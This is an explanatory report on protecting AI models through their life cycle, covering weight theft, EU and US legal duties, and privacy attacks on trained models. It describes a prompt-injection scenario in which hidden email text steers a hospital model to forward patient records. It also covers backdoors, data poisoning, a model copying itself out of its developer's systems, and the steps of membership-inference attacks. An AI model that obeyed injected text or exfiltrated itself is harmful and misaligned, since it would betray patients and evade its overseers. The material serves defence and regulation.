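# Securing AI models across their life cycle: training data, weights, integrations and legal duties

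## What does it mean to secure an AI model from training to retirement?

An AI model is a computer system whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers set during training, called weights or parameters. In a language model, which produces text, the weights determine how the words of a question or document turn into the words of an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Securing a model means protecting the weights, the training data and the service built on them, from the collection of the first training data to the deletion of the last copy. An attacker may want to steal the weights, change how the model behaves, recover private information from it or put it out of service.

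### Weights, and why one file is worth so much

Training is a long series of small corrections. The computer shows the model a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the developer stops and saves the weights. For the largest models, these run to terabytes, according to a study of weight theft by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Smaller models fit on equipment that a single hospital can buy.

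Such a file is expensive to produce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $490 million. The figure is uncertain because it rests on vague public statements by xAI. It also leaves out most of what a developer spends to produce a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs were also a minority of this spending at two smaller Chinese companies, at about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai.

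A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of all this without paying for it. Weights are unusual in being both very valuable and very compact. To use them, according to RAND, the thief needs only the computing power to run the model, which costs far less than training it, and the architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into. The shape of the weights may reveal the architecture. The thief does not get the knowledge of how to build the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this knowledge is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that nobody can isolate it as a single file.

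Weights are also somewhat easier to guard than a model's other ingredients. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and much training data comes from public sources. Most people who use a model never need to read the whole weights file, so its holder can deny them access to it.

### One model, six stages

There is no agreed way to divide an AI model's life cycle into phases. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) acknowledges this and uses five: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The European standards body ETSI adopted the same five in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A slightly finer division, into data collection, training, storage, deployment, update and retirement, makes it easier to see who holds what at each point.

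A hypothetical hospital group licenses a language model from a developer and receives a copy of the weights to run on its own servers. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The group uses several thousand past patient letters so that the model can draft discharge letters in the hospital's style. Finally, it connects the model to staff email and the electronic patient record.

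Hospitals already do most of this. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 500-bed Swiss hospital that fine-tuned the openly available model Mixtral 8×7B on its own notes, after software had replaced the patients' identifying details. For each of three kinds of case, 1,028 to 1,920 notes were enough, and two graphics cards could run the models. Four physicians who tried to tell the models' notes from human ones were right 51.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. In Germany, Hamburg's university hospital has drafted discharge letters since 2024 with ARGO, a system from its subsidiary IDM, and the Schön Klinik group has used it for the same purpose since August 2026. ARGO runs on the hospital's own machines, reads from the patient record, the laboratory and the archive, and writes its results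 back. The invented group goes further only in adding email.

At the first stage, collection, the hospital's asset is the set of letters. Someone may leave an export on a shared drive, or the software that strips out names may miss some. Someone may also plant or alter letters so that the trained model misbehaves, an attack called data poisoning. The developer holds a second, far larger dataset, often gathered from the public web, which the hospital will probably never see. ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", and therefore requires them to document where public data came from and how they obtained it. If the developer misses poisoned data, the hospital licenses a model trained on it.

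Training puts the letters, the licensed weights and a lot of third-party software on the same machines, which may belong to the hospital or to a cloud company. A downloaded component may contain malicious code. The licensed model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a chosen trigger. ETSI wants developers to do this work in a separate environment and to keep non-public training data only there.

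Once training ends, the developer stores its original weights, and the hospital stores a copy of them along with its own fine-tuned version. QLoRA, the method the Swiss team used, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a modest set of additional ones, so everything the model learned from the patient letters can fit in a file much smaller than the model itself. An intruder or a disloyal employee could steal a copy of either set of weights (exfiltration) or replace it with an altered one. To guard against replacement, ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the components they hand over. A hash is a short string computed from a file that changes if the file does, so the hospital can check that it received what the developer sent.

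Deployment changes the security problem because the model now reads text that strangers wrote. The assets to protect are the running service, its logs and every account it can use. For example, an email to a hospital ward might contain hidden text telling the model to look up a patient and forward the record. If the model follows that text as though a doctor had typed it, the hospital has suffered a prompt injection, an attack that requires no access to the weights. The damage depends on what the integrations, meaning the connections to email and records, allow the model to do. ETSI's rule is that an AI system should get only the permissions its function requires.

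An update can change behaviour that hospital staff had tested and approved. This can happen when the developer ships a new version, the hospital repeats its fine-tuning, or an administrator rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing it afresh. It also recommends that whoever runs the system be able to restore a known good state. To do so, the hospital must keep old weights, which gives it more copies to protect.

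Retirement is the stage organisations most easily neglect. When the hospital switches the model off, the backups, exported letters, logs and passwords for connected accounts remain until someone removes them. ETSI requires the secure deletion of data and configuration details. Deleting the letters alone may not be enough, because the fine-tuned weights may still hold traces of them.

### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

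Security specialists usually sort their goals into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something, integrity means that only authorised people can change it, and availability means that it works when people need it. For the hospital, these goals mean the following.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
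| Training data | Outsiders cannot read the patient letters | Nobody can add false letters or alter real ones | The hospital can retrain from an intact copy |
| Weights | Nobody can carry off the licensed or the fine-tuned file | Nobody can edit or swap a file unnoticed | A clean backup exists if ransomware locks the original |
| Deployed service | Answers and logs do not show a patient's details to people with no right to them | Text from outside cannot steer drafts or actions | Wards can still produce letters during an attack or an outage |

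Different holders of a model will care about different cells. RAND's study deals only with theft of the weights, the natural worry of a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Theft of the base weights would not matter to the hospital if it had started from a model that anyone can download. But a corrupted model that leaves a drug allergy out of a discharge letter could seriously harm a patient.

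France's data protection authority, the CNIL, judges in *Ensuring the security of an AI system’s development* (2026) that the most likely risks today lie in the components around the model, such as backups, interfaces and communications. The most exotic attacks therefore don't deserve the most attention. An attacker who wants the patient letters may find it easier to exploit an ordinary software flaw than to attempt membership inference, which means working out from a model's responses whether a given record was in its training data. This is fairly good news for the hospital, because its security staff already know how to do much of the work. They still need a separate analysis of the risks specific to AI, and the CNIL asks for both this and ordinary security work.

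### Who does what

Three kinds of organisation handle a model. The developer trains the original. A second company may adapt it, for example by fine-tuning. The deployer uses the result. The hospital group is both adapter and deployer. ETSI defines the roles differently. Its "developer" includes anyone who adapts a model, and its "system operator" is roughly the deployer. It also adds a "data custodian", who controls permissions for the data and is responsible for its integrity. The European Union's AI Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", and ETSI notes that an operator who changes a system can become a provider.

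Many hospitals deploy AI models but don't develop them. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports on a Dutch academic hospital with about 1,300 beds. Its drafting tool came from Epic Systems, which also supplies its patient records system, and ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud. Epic chose and maintained the model, and the research team could neither configure nor replace it. A hospital in that position has no weights to protect, but its patient records still pass through the service, and it depends on its suppliers for nearly all information about the model.

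Privacy law adds two roles that cut across these. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) defines the controller as whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor as whoever handles the data on the controller's behalf. The CNIL considers a provider a controller if it fine-tunes an existing model for its own purpose on a dataset it assembled itself, as the hospital group does. If the hospital hired a contractor to fine-tune the model to its precise instructions, the contractor would be a processor, bound to follow those instructions, keep the letters secure and alert the hospital to any problem. But if the hospital merely names a goal and leaves the contractor to design everything else, the CNIL regards the contractor as the controller. Who carries the legal duty therefore depends on who made the decisions about the data, not on technical job titles.

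### How a model differs from ordinary software

Much of the above would apply to any valuable program. Three differences explain why models need something extra.

An engineer can search a program's source code for the instruction that sends email, but a model's weights file contains billions of numbers. Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a model, but nobody can yet go through the file and list everything the model will do. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes new capabilities as unpredictable and the workings of models as insufficiently researched. The hospital therefore has to rely on testing, which shows only how the model responds to the inputs someone thought to try, so a backdoor can go undetected. The fingerprint check proves that the file is the one the developer sent, but not that the developer's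 file was sound.

Unlike a word processor, which does not contain the letters people type in it, a model may also hold traces of its training data. A model fine-tuned on patient letters might contain parts of them, so its holder may have to guard the weights as carefully as the letters.

The last difference is that a developer has less control over a leaked model than over a leaked program. Nobody can recall either one, but a program's maker can usually keep shipping fixes that users want and shut out old versions that depend on its servers. A copied model needs no contact with its developer, so whoever has it can run it offline, ignore later corrections and remove the built-in safeguards by further fine-tuning. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. It adds that once weights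 are public, securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. That is true for keeping the weights secret, but a hospital that runs a public model still has to make sure that nobody has tampered with its copy.

Companies at first guarded model weights mainly as intellectual property to keep from competitors. As models grew more capable, RAND and others argued that stolen weights could endanger the public, which gave governments a stake in how well companies protect them. Lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have since responded to that concern with legal duties, which add to the older duty in privacy law to keep personal data secure.

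## Which laws require a developer to protect the model itself?

Few laws deal specifically with the security of AI models. The European Union's AI Act has two provisions on it, one for AI systems in sensitive uses and one for the most capable general-purpose models. Both require a level of security but don't specify how high it must be. In the United States, the main rules come from California, New York and Illinois and apply only to the largest developers, who must publish their security practices and follow them.

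### High-risk systems: Article 15

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by use. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. It can also be high-risk as part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. The main duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops the system and puts its name on it.

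The security requirement is in Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives in full. A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life cycle. It must also resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting a weakness. "Where appropriate", the provider must guard against five dangers specific to AI: data poisoning, model poisoning (interference with pre-trained components used in training), inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

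Model poisoning matters most to companies that build on components made by others. If the hospital group's system were high-risk, the base model it licensed would be a pre-trained component, and the group would have to consider whether someone had tampered with the model before delivery.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers tampering with a model more clearly than theft of its weights. Its central sentence concerns attempts to alter the system, and copying the weights doesn't alter it. Theft may count as a confidentiality attack, but the article doesn't define that term. The preamble's only example of a confidentiality attack on a trained model is membership inference, which reveals information about the training data but doesn't copy the weights.

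Engineers can also be confused by how the EU AI Act and machine learning research use the word "robustness" differently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that robustness research in machine learning deals with unwanted changes in a model's outputs, whether or not an attacker caused them. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and deliberate attacks in another. A provider that has shown its model can cope with blurred scans has therefore not yet addressed doctored scans.

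None of this applies yet. Article 15 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days beforehand the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reason is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

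Under the same regulation, a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a system before those dates can keep selling copies of the same type and model without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. The regulation doesn't settle whether new weights count as such a change, so a vendor that retrains its model every few months will have to decide for itself. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

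Some providers will be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, from routers to software. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the product's formal declaration of conformity covers them. The EU has also given the Commission power to limit parts of Article 15 for Annex I products whose own safety law protects people at least as well.

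A provider that breaches Article 15 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the amendments extended this rule to slightly larger companies.

### The most capable general-purpose models: Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to models themselves, whatever people use them for. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk, and the Commission can designate others.

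Renting enough chips to perform 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the work takes about 7 million chip-hours, at a rental price of $2 an hour. The American state laws start at 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million.

Article 55 requires the provider to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The preamble mentions threats such as accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and attempts to get round safety measures, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties, so the legal test remains whether the protection is "adequate".

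This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, with the same ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Digital Omnibus did not change the duty itself.

Article 55 binds only companies that put a model on the EU market. A developer that trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research may owe no duty under the Act for that model, even though a thief would probably want it more than any model on sale.

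### What the Code of Practice asks for

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) describes what "adequate" protection might mean. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from companies and other groups, and signing it is voluntary. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that does not sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show adequate protection another way.

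In Commitment 6, signatories commit to protecting their models and physical infrastructure so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release stay acceptable. Each developer first writes a Security Goal naming the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The code does not name foreign intelligence services. A leading developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them, but a smaller one might try. RAND's security levels, in contrast, specify in advance the kind of attacker to defend against.

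Appendix 4 then lists security measures, starting with standard ones such as multi-factor authentication, software updates and filters against phishing emails. Others protect the weights specifically. The developer keeps a register of every device and location that stores a copy. Software controls access on those devices and raises an alert if someone copies the weights to a machine the company doesn't manage. The weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit, with the keys in a tamper-resistant chip. The machine decrypts them only into temporary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.

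Weights are most exposed while the model is running, because the chips have to read them. To protect them at that stage, the code suggests using confidential computing "as appropriate", which isolates a computation inside the processor so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. The developer must also limit which people and programs can reach the weights, review that access at least every six months, and check the software involved for weaknesses. Limiting the rate of output slows any attempt to smuggle out a very large file.

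The code also calls for background checks on anyone who might get access to unreleased weights. It classes a model that copies itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat, and calls for developers to run models in sandboxes (closed-off environments) to prevent this. Its measures against insider threats also include checking training data for signs of tampering. Under the code, developers test their security with mock attacks, outside reviews and rewards for people who report flaws, and have a security team watch for intrusions.

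Each measure has an objective, which binds signatories more firmly than the measure itself. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice in the report it gives the AI Office before release. It can also introduce measures in stages as its models become more capable. This flexibility seems sensible, since a fixed list would soon be out of date, but it means a signature alone doesn't show which defences a company has.

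The commitment ends for a model once its weights are deleted or available for anyone to download. It also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model, because nobody gains much by stealing a model when a better one is free. As better models become free, more of the older ones become exempt.

The exemption has two weaknesses. The first is the word "inferior", because a model can be worse than a public one overall but better at, say, designing viruses. The code requires benchmark scores on both general and dangerous abilities when the AI Office lets developers skip some safety work for a model that resembles an earlier one, but it doesn't require them for the security exemption.

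The exemption's other weakness is that it removes the whole commitment, including the measures against sabotage. A model may still answer millions of people's questions when a better one is free to download, so it needs protection from tampering even if nobody would bother to steal it. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so a provider that relied on the exemption would still have to defend its security as adequate.

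### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 7 July 2026. The three laws use materially identical thresholds, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client note *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such models whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million.

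Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. In Illinois, one of the ten topics the framework must cover is the security of "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". SB 53 has the same clause. The clause does not mention the training data, the running service or the accounts connected to it.

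The Illinois General Assembly did not define "unreleased". The word might refer to models that customers cannot use yet, in which case the duty would end on launch day. More probably it refers to weights that the developer has not published, so the duty would still cover a model that people can use only through a website. The text supports this reading because the Act defines a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others, and doesn't use it here. A court would probably also hesitate to conclude that lawmakers wanted protection to end just as a model became popular.

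The Illinois duties take effect in two steps. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not cover how it protects its models. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The framework, including its passage on weights, becomes compulsory on 1 January 2028. Few companies are likely to benefit from the delay, since Latham & Watkins expect the Illinois law to cover almost every developer that the Californian or New York law covers.

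The annual audit also starts in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. No other American state requires one. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted framework, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises without taking notes. These restrictions make sense because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would be useful to a thief. Latham & Watkins expect qualified auditors to be scarce at first because ordinary auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the Act requires.

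A large developer that fails to publish its framework, breaks it or skips the audit risks a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for every violation after that. Only the state's attorney general can sue. New York sets the same maximums, while California's maximum is $1 million even for later violations.

| Law | Who must act | What they must protect, and against what | From when | Maximum penalty |
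|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | The system, including training data and pre-trained components, against manipulation and attacks on confidentiality | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The model and its physical infrastructure; the article names no particular attack | 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
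| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer, as the developer's own framework describes | 1 January 2026 | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the same two thresholds | A published framework, similar to California's | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Developers above the same two thresholds | Unreleased weights, as in California, with a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2028 (disclosure statement from 1 January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

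### Keeping a promise and reaching a standard

In Illinois in 2028, a large developer that promises strict controls, including encrypting its weights at all times, will break the law if it leaves one server unencrypted. A less careful large developer that promises only passwords and an access log may well comply by providing just those. Companies' lawyers will notice this and may advise them to promise less.

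Several parts of the Act discourage a developer from writing a weak framework or ignoring it. The developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, so a weak framework would compare poorly with its competitors'. It must publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification, so it cannot quietly weaken a commitment. It may not make materially false statements about whether it follows its framework. The attorney general might also argue that a page about passwords isn't a framework, because a framework's purpose is to manage catastrophic risk. No court has yet considered an Illinois framework.

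Publication also works less well for security than for other topics. The Act lets developers make any redactions needed to protect their cybersecurity. They must describe what they removed, where they can do so safely, and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders who might have embarrassed a company into better practice will therefore see rather little of the passage on weights. The auditor sees all of it, but mainly checks whether the developer complied with the Act, not whether its defences would stop a capable thief.

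In Europe, too, each developer writes its own target, the Security Goal. The difference is that the AI Office can conclude that a provider's protection is inadequate even if the provider did everything it promised, and can seek a fine on that basis. European fines can also be much larger. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3% of turnover is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

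### An export control that came and went

For a few months in 2025, the United States was preparing to control exports of model weights as it controls exports of some weapons technology. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Along with many rules on chips, it required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies, and it did not cover weights that anyone could download.

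Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it was rescinding the framework, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The guidance it issued that day covered advanced chips and the use of computing power to train models for foreign military purposes.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, Latham & Watkins report. Unlike a licence requirement, the review lets developers decline. A future federal regime could also displace part of the Illinois law, which lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead if the state designates that rule as equivalent. The conditions for designation cover incident reporting, audits and the reduction of catastrophic risk, but don't specifically mention model weights.

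Even if it had been in force, the export control would have protected model weights only indirectly. It would have restricted where a lawful holder could send them and given prosecutors an extra charge against anyone who sent them elsewhere. The licence requirement would have done little to stop a foreign hacker, who would have ignored it.

### Trade secrets: a reward for being careful

Trade-secret law gives developers a reason to protect their weights, but doesn't require them to. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information counts as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year has a similar test. Weights that only their developer holds fit this definition well.

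An owner that meets the test can sue someone who steals or knowingly misuses the weights, and can ask a court to stop their use. In the United States, the thief may also go to prison. An owner that left the file in unprotected online storage isn't fined, but may lose trade secret protection. Whether an owner's precautions were reasonable depends on the circumstances. Courts generally look at measures such as access restrictions and confidentiality agreements, and would presumably expect more for a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars than for a customer list. The register of copies and the access checks in the EU's code would be good evidence of reasonable precautions.

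This incentive is weaker when the loss would fall on strangers rather than on the company itself. For example, trade-secret law gives a developer no reason to keep paying to protect an old model that no longer earns money but could still help someone attack a power grid. The law also does little against a thief in a country that won't enforce the judgment, and it stops protecting the weights once the owner publishes them.

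### What counts as adequate?

Technical standards usually supply the outside measure that words like "appropriate", "adequate" and "reasonable" need. EU law presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

There is no harmonised standard for security yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, published in October 2026, covers quality management. The others, including any on cybersecurity, are still in development. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points to the Code of Practice instead. But as the European Parliament notes, only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. A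 company that follows the code in full could still, in principle, be found to have inadequate security.

Companies can also follow two voluntary documents, the UK government's code and the ETSI standard that grew out of it, EN 304 223. Both set out 13 principles, from staff training to secure disposal. They use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but they bind only organisations that choose to follow them or sign a contract requiring them to. Unlike the American state laws, they apply to companies of any size and to the entire system. For example, they call for a developer that offers its model through an online interface to limit how quickly customers can query it, which makes it harder to copy the model or overwhelm its defences.

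The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has added AI to its existing security guidance piece by piece. In 2024 it published a supplement to its advice on secure software development, in which it advised developers to protect weights, training data and configuration settings from unauthorised access and change. In August 2025 it proposed a set of "overlays" that would adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular situations, such as using someone else's generative model, fine-tuning a model to make predictions, or running AI agents. That design suits organisations like the hospital, which mostly need to know which of their existing controls to change. In December 2025 NIST published a draft profile that organises AI-related security work under its general cybersecurity framework.

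None of these NIST documents binds a private developer directly, but the laws give them some influence. An Illinois developer that writes in its framework that it follows a NIST practice must then follow that practice. Signatories of the EU code must tell the AI Office how far their security matches international standards or guidance such as RAND's study of weight theft. A company defending its trade secrets can more easily argue that its measures are reasonable if they match what a national standards body recommends.

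### Who falls outside

Most organisations that hold a model fall far outside the frontier laws. If the hospital group fine-tuned its model on two H100 chips for a month, it would use about 2 × 10^21 operations, or a fifty-thousandth of the American threshold. Fine-tuning doesn't normally bring the group under Article 55 either, because under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original.

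Under what is surely the better reading of the Illinois text, a hospital group that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model would not become a "frontier developer". The definition covers someone who trains a frontier model using computing power above the threshold, which the hospital would not do. But the text counts the computing power of the original training together with that of later fine-tuning, so a very literal reading might make the group a large frontier developer if its revenue were above $500 million. A large company planning to adapt such a model would be wise to ask a lawyer.

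The revenue threshold also leaves out start-ups with rich investors, a group that may matter more. Such a company can spend $140 million on training long before it sells anything. In Illinois it would be a frontier developer and would have to publish a short transparency report about each new model. It would not have to write a framework, so it would not have to explain how it guards its weights, even though they would be just as useful to a thief as a large company's. Cloud companies that store weights for others are also outside these duties unless they train frontier models themselves.

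Article 15 will apply to some smaller organisations because it depends on how a system is used, regardless of the company's size. A tool that only drafts discharge letters is probably not high-risk, but it could be if its maker intended it to guide diagnosis or treatment, since it might then be a medical device. A hospital that only uses another organisation's high-risk system doesn't have to meet Article 15 itself, but it must follow the provider's instructions.

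The hospital's licence may still require it to keep the base model's weights confidential, and the hospital could face a claim for damages if it fails. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive requires medium-sized and large healthcare providers to manage risks to their networks and information systems, which would include a server running a model. Neither duty is specific to the weights the hospital trained on its own patients' letters. The most specific protection for those weights comes from privacy law, and whether it applies depends on what information someone could extract from them.

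## Can personal data be recovered from a trained model?

Personal data can sometimes be recovered from a trained model. Researchers have recovered names, phone numbers and long passages of text from language models. In a 2026 test, an attacker who knew only patients' appointment details could use a model trained on medical notes to learn whether some of them had HIV. Most training data is never recovered this way. The amount that is recovered depends on how often the text was repeated, how the developer trained the model, and what the attacker already has.

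### Why models memorise

A language model is trained to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Memorising the text improves these predictions, so training favours memorisation where the weights have room for it. A model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage a much higher probability than it gives similar text it was not trained on.

Repetition in the training data is the best-documented cause of memorisation. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose training data included a web page that listed links to Reddit, some of them many times. Given the start of a link and 10,000 attempts, the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred 33 times or more, but failed on three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version, with about a twelfth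 of the parameters, reproduced none, so model size matters too. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that later studies also found that memorisation rises with both model size and repetition.

Rare records are at risk for a different reason. A model can learn to predict "lungs clear" from thousands of patient notes without storing any one of them. But other records don't help it predict an unusual patient's details, so it has to memorise more of that patient's record. The most exposed records are probably those whose contents appear in few places in the dataset but are repeated there. GPT-2 memorised an 87-character string that occurred ten times on one web page and on no other. Medical records often fit this pattern, because doctors copy text from a patient's earlier notes into new ones.

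*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Developers used to think that large models memorised hardly anything, because they predicted new text almost as well as their training text. GPT-2's average error was only about 10% lower on its training data, but the model predicted a small number of passages far too well, which the average did not show.

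### What each attack needs

| Attack | What the attacker learns | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | The record itself and the model's confidence scores; for the strongest attacks, also similar data and enough computing power to train dozens of comparison models |
| Model inversion | An approximation of some training data, such as a blurred face | A target, such as a person's name, and either confidence scores or the weights |
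| Training-data extraction | Exact or nearly exact passages | The ability to send queries; knowing part of the text helps a great deal |

An attacker who already has someone's record can use membership inference to learn whether it was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, finding that the record was included would reveal the person's diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that an attacker could infer membership using only queries to the model. One of their test datasets consisted of hospital discharge records.

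The standard attack today is the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The attacker trains many comparison models on similar data, half of them with the target record and half without. The attacker then takes the probability p that each model assigns to the correct answer on that record and converts it to log(p/(1−p)), because the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve. This produces one curve for the models trained on the record and another for the rest. The attacker computes the real model's score on the record in the same way, then divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data.

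LiRA works best on rare or unusual records, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), but training the comparison models takes too much compute to be practical for large models.

Model inversion lets an attacker who has only a label, such as a person's name, approximate the training data behind it. Suppose a company trains a model to recognise its employees' faces. An attacker can start with a random image and repeatedly change it to raise the model's confidence that it shows a particular employee. The result is usually a blurred composite of that person's photos, but it can still be enough to recognise them.

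### How often is a positive result right?

Suppose a membership test flags 10% of the people whose records were in the training data and 0.1% of everyone else. An attacker runs it on 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the data. The test flags 100 of those 1,000 and 99 of the other 99,000, so about half of the 199 people flagged were in the training data.

In general, the share of positive results that are right is

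πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of people who were in the data, T is the share of them that the test flags, and F is the share of everyone else that it flags. If half of the 100,000 people had been in the data, the same test would have been right 99% of the time. Many published evaluations assume exactly that even split, which makes the attacks look more reliable than they would usually be.

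These error rates are realistic for a poorly trained model. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained 256 comparison models to attack a classifier of small photographs. The attack identified 10.3% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. They then retrained the classifier with standard techniques that stop a model from fitting its training examples too closely, and the attack found 2.7%. When they used the same techniques to fine-tune a model already trained on other images, the attack found 0.5%. The classifier's accuracy also rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. At a detection rate of 0.5%, only about one in twenty of the people flagged in the example above would have been in the data.

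A test that is right about only half the people it flags would be poor evidence in court, but it could still do harm. Before the test, the attacker knew only that each person had a 1% chance of being in the data. The test gives the attacker a list of 199 people who each have a 50% chance, which may be enough for blackmail.

### Does membership inference work on large language models?

Developers often train large language models on each document only once, so a single document has little effect on the weights. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether a strong attack could still reveal if a document was in the training data. They trained more than 4,000 comparison models, with up to a billion parameters, on web text.

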